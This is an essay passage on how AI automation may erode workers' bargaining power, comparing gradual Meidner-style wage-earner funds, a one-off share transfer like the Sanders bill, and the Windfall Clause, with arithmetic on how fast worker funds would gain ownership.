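Many socialists and AI safety writers assume that workers lose bargaining power as machines become able to do their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues write more about unemployment than about strikes, but they too want terms settled before the technology arrives.

The loss will probably be uneven. A strike by translators might already do little damage, whereas one by the electricians who wire data centres could hold up the whole industry. The economic model by Growiec and colleagues implies that if AI can do most but not all essential tasks, people who can do the rest will be scarce and well paid. For a while, a small group of workers might have more power than ever. They could use it to win something for everyone, or just to raise their own pay.

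Socialists who accept the premise have reason to seek ownership while workers can still exert pressure through strikes and votes. Furendal and O'Neill think Meidner's plan suits today's economy better than that of the 1970s, and they value it partly for changing ownership gradually. But a gradual plan is risky if automation is fast. At a 10% rate of profit, funds that received new shares worth 20% of profits each year would own about 18% of a company after ten years and a third after twenty. If machines could do nearly all the work by then, the workers would be minority shareholders who could no longer strike. To reach a majority within ten years, the funds would need shares worth about 72% of profits every year. People who expect fast automation therefore have reason to prefer a single large transfer like the one in the Sanders bill.

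Firms would have to sign a pledge before one of them pulls clearly ahead, which could happen while most people still have jobs. A longtermist who favours the Windfall Clause will therefore want signatures now, even on modest terms. A socialist may see no need to settle for a tenth of the profits while workers can still bargain for more. A legislature can act even after one firm has pulled ahead and workers have lost their bargaining power, as long as voters can still elect it and it can still make the companies obey.

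If the premise is wrong and the economy still needs people, waiting will do fairly little harm, because workers could still strike in 2046 and governments could still tax the companies. If the premise is right, those who wait may have nothing left to bargain with. Even someone who thinks full automation unlikely therefore has a reason to act early, but not to accept every early offer. If workers gave up their right to ask for more in return for a small payment, they would be bound by that deal even if they turned out to be as hard to replace as ever.
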